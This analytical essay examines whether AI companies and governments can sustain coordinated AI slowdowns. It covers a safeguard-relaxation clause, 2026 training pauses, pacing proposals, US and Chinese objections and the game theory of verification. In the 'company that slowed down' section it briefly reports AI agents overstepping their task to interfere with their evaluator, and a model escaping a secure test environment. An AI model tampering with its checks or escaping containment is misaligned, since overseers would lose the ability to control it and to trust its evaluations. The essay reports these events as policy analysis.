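Only something a rival has done can trigger OpenAI's clause. A forecast or a rival's lead is not enough, and a developer well behind OpenAI could still trigger the clause by carelessly releasing a dangerous model. The escalator clause of the 1936 naval treaty also depended on a rival's actions.

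OpenAI loses little by waiting for proof because it keeps developing models in the meantime, and a company can loosen a safeguard much faster than it can make up for months of lost research. A clause like this would be riskier for a company that had agreed to stop training.

The requirement to stay more protective than the rival also prevents a race to the bottom among companies that adopt the clause, but a company that hasn't adopted it can still lead them to weaken their safeguards. Suppose safeguards are rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival had adopted the same clause, it could not respond by dropping to 3, because OpenAI would still be more careful. But a rival that had promised nothing could drop to 3, and OpenAI could then drop to 4.

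OpenAI could be tempted to use the clause for commercial reasons, since safeguards are expensive and can annoy customers. But the clause is a poor excuse, because the company would have to state its reason publicly and show that it was still more careful than its rival.

Google DeepMind adopted a safety framework broadly similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within months of that policy's first version. Semafor reports that DeepMind's chief executive, like Anthropic's, has suggested that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Such a doubt about pausing alone is weaker evidence than a written term allowing the company to relax its safeguards.

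### A company that slowed down anyway

OpenAI slowed down on its own in August 2026, while every competitor was free to continue. In one incident, its agents had gone beyond their assigned task and tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. There were also early signs that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research." Monitoring alone used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored.

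The two-week pause was short compared with the four months by which open-weight models have trailed the leaders on average, but longer than the eight days OpenAI later took to catch up with Anthropic's best model. OpenAI therefore risked losing ground to its closest competitors, and it did not use their progress as a reason to keep training. Prescott reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in late September, after one of them broke out of a secure testing environment.

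These pauses are evidence that competition does not always prevent restraint, but they do not show that a company would hold back for long. OpenAI released Astra soon afterward, having concluded in *Path to Astra* on September 1 that the model did reach the Critical level and needed stronger safeguards. The company also had selfish reasons to pause, since another escape could have brought lawsuits or new regulation. By September it was also short of computing power, and a company with too few chips for its customers gives up less by training more slowly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

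To restart after its August pause, OpenAI checked research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and many were still on hold when it published its account. The process was slow because the company wanted stronger security first. In an emergency it could have restarted sooner by skipping that work, so how long a restart takes may depend partly on how much risk a company will accept when it fears falling behind.

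### The call to slow down together

In 2026 many people inside the AI companies argued that the companies should slow down together. On July 28 more than 1,100 employees signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort on tools for pacing automated AI development. By mid-September nearly 1,400 had signed (Leicht and Singer 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). The letter did not commit anyone to slowing down. Singer explains that verification tools would let companies prove they were keeping their word, but the science behind them is still young.

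Amodei then called for pacing in September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, all supported the call. At an earlier staff meeting, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with competitors, Siddiqui reports.

In his second essay, in November, Amodei proposed legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That wait would only just fit within the average four-month lag of open-weight models, and companies could keep using their older models during it.

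OpenAI also made proposals that month. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested such limits, with a shared measure called perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that a developer holding back alone can lose ground, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The summary also reports that the exact threshold for the first safety check remains open.

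A company gives up very little by supporting a pause that would apply to everyone and does not yet exist. The endorsements suggest that these leaders might accept restraint if their competitors did too, but they don't show what any of them would do two years into an agreement with a holdout gaining on them. Leicht points out that the industry had not agreed on what to limit, which could be the abilities of models, the computing power for research, or the balance between building new models and running existing ones. He adds that some AI companies did not support pacing at all, and that the president might be able to use antitrust law against companies that coordinated.

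### Governments that would not join

The American government gave competition with China as a reason not to slow AI development. In September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI companies to be held accountable for what they create, but also thought it important to stay ahead. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites both remarks from Reuters reports.

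David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected on other grounds. According to Axios, he called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies shape the rules to benefit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, even if the plan would also reduce risk, because large companies can afford compulsory testing more easily than small ones. Trump objected more broadly, telling the United Nations in September that the United States would encourage AI, "not rein it in," and comparing worries about AI safety to hoaxes. After meeting Xi, he said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too.

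Of these objections, only Johnson's and Bessent's depend on a rival's growth. If the United States ever joined an agreement that left China out, their fear of that growth would become a reason to leave. Sacks and Trump might well reject a pacing agreement even if China stopped advancing.

The Chinese government also refused, and its foreign ministry dismissed the American warnings as fearmongering. In the Global Times article, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua argued that companies whose lead is shrinking want everyone else to slow down, and predicted that "no company will actually slow down." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the safety argument a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead.

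Ma's prediction was already wrong when he made it, because OpenAI had paused some of its training a month earlier. His account of the motive is more plausible, because a joint slowdown could preserve an American lead that a unilateral one would shrink. The stricter chip controls that Amodei requested in the same essay could also preserve it. But Ma's argument requires that the lead was shrinking, and Epoch AI's figures do not show this for the lead over open-weight models. The article relies instead on a Stanford report that put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent. State media also have an interest in presenting any American proposal as containment, so the article is better evidence of how Beijing wants people to see the slowdown than of what its leaders privately believe.

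Singer expects China's position could change if Chinese companies see more signs of catastrophic risk in their models. A state that has refused to join an agreement may therefore join later, but former partners may be less willing to take back a state that joined and then left.

If the governments most afraid of being overtaken refuse to sign an agreement, those that do sign will be less fearful than average. Their agreement may therefore last longer than today's rhetoric suggests, but more governments would remain outside it.

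### Pressure and second place

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. If both countries slowed down equally, the one ahead would stay ahead. Goldstein and Salib conclude that the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual agreement.

Such a threat could lead China to join an agreement, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose racing is worth 50 to China because it might catch up, while permanent second place under an agreement is worth only 40. China would then not join. If any form of throttling lowered the value of racing by 15, to 35, joining would be the better choice. Terms that let China narrow the gap could have the same effect without a threat, for instance by raising the agreement's value to 55.

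An agreement that rests on pressure lasts only as long as the pressure works. Suppose China becomes better able to withstand throttling, so that it lowers China's payoff by 5 instead of 15. Racing is then worth 45 again, and China has a reason to leave. American officials could foresee this and might leave first. The United States would also have to convince China that the pressure would end once China signed and would not return, which China has reason to doubt after years of export controls. Better terms for China would make the agreement more durable in this respect, because China would want to stay, but they would require the United States to accept a smaller lead, which Johnson and Bessent oppose.

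### A pact without trust

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues that the two countries can cooperate without agreeing on much. She says neither government gains from losing control of AI systems that copy themselves, escape oversight or help someone cause a biological disaster. She proposes that the two sides agree in advance on warning signs, such as a rapid increase in how much AI research AI does by itself or an unusual jump in computing power, rather than negotiate how fast AI should develop. When the signs appeared, specified kinds of development would slow or stop until safeguards caught up.

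This design helps keep members in the agreement. Until the warning signs appear, everyone can develop AI at full speed, so a holdout gains nothing on them and nobody builds up a restart lag. But the limits would take effect when AI was improving fastest, and a holdout could then gain the most from a few months of its rivals' restraint. An agreement might look solid for years because its members had never had to slow down.

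Anthropic had full access to its own models and still could not tell whether some of them had crossed thresholds it had written itself. Two rival governments would have less information and more reason to argue, so they would probably disagree about whether the signs had appeared. Computing power would be easier to agree on than the other signs because it is a quantity, though inspectors would still have to find the chips.

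Wagman accepts that verification will never be perfect. She wants cheating to be detectable and punished heavily enough that complying is the better choice. The detection rate this requires depends on how much a country could gain by cheating. If successful cheating gains it 30 and getting caught loses it 20, complying is the better choice when inspectors would catch more than 60 percent of cheats. If secret development could bring a much larger advantage, worth 300, they would have to catch about 94 percent, and the penalty would still have to hurt a country that might by then be far stronger. A pact is therefore easier to keep while both governments expect only ordinary advantages from AI. If either came to expect a decisive strategic advantage, the same inspections and penalties might no longer be enough.
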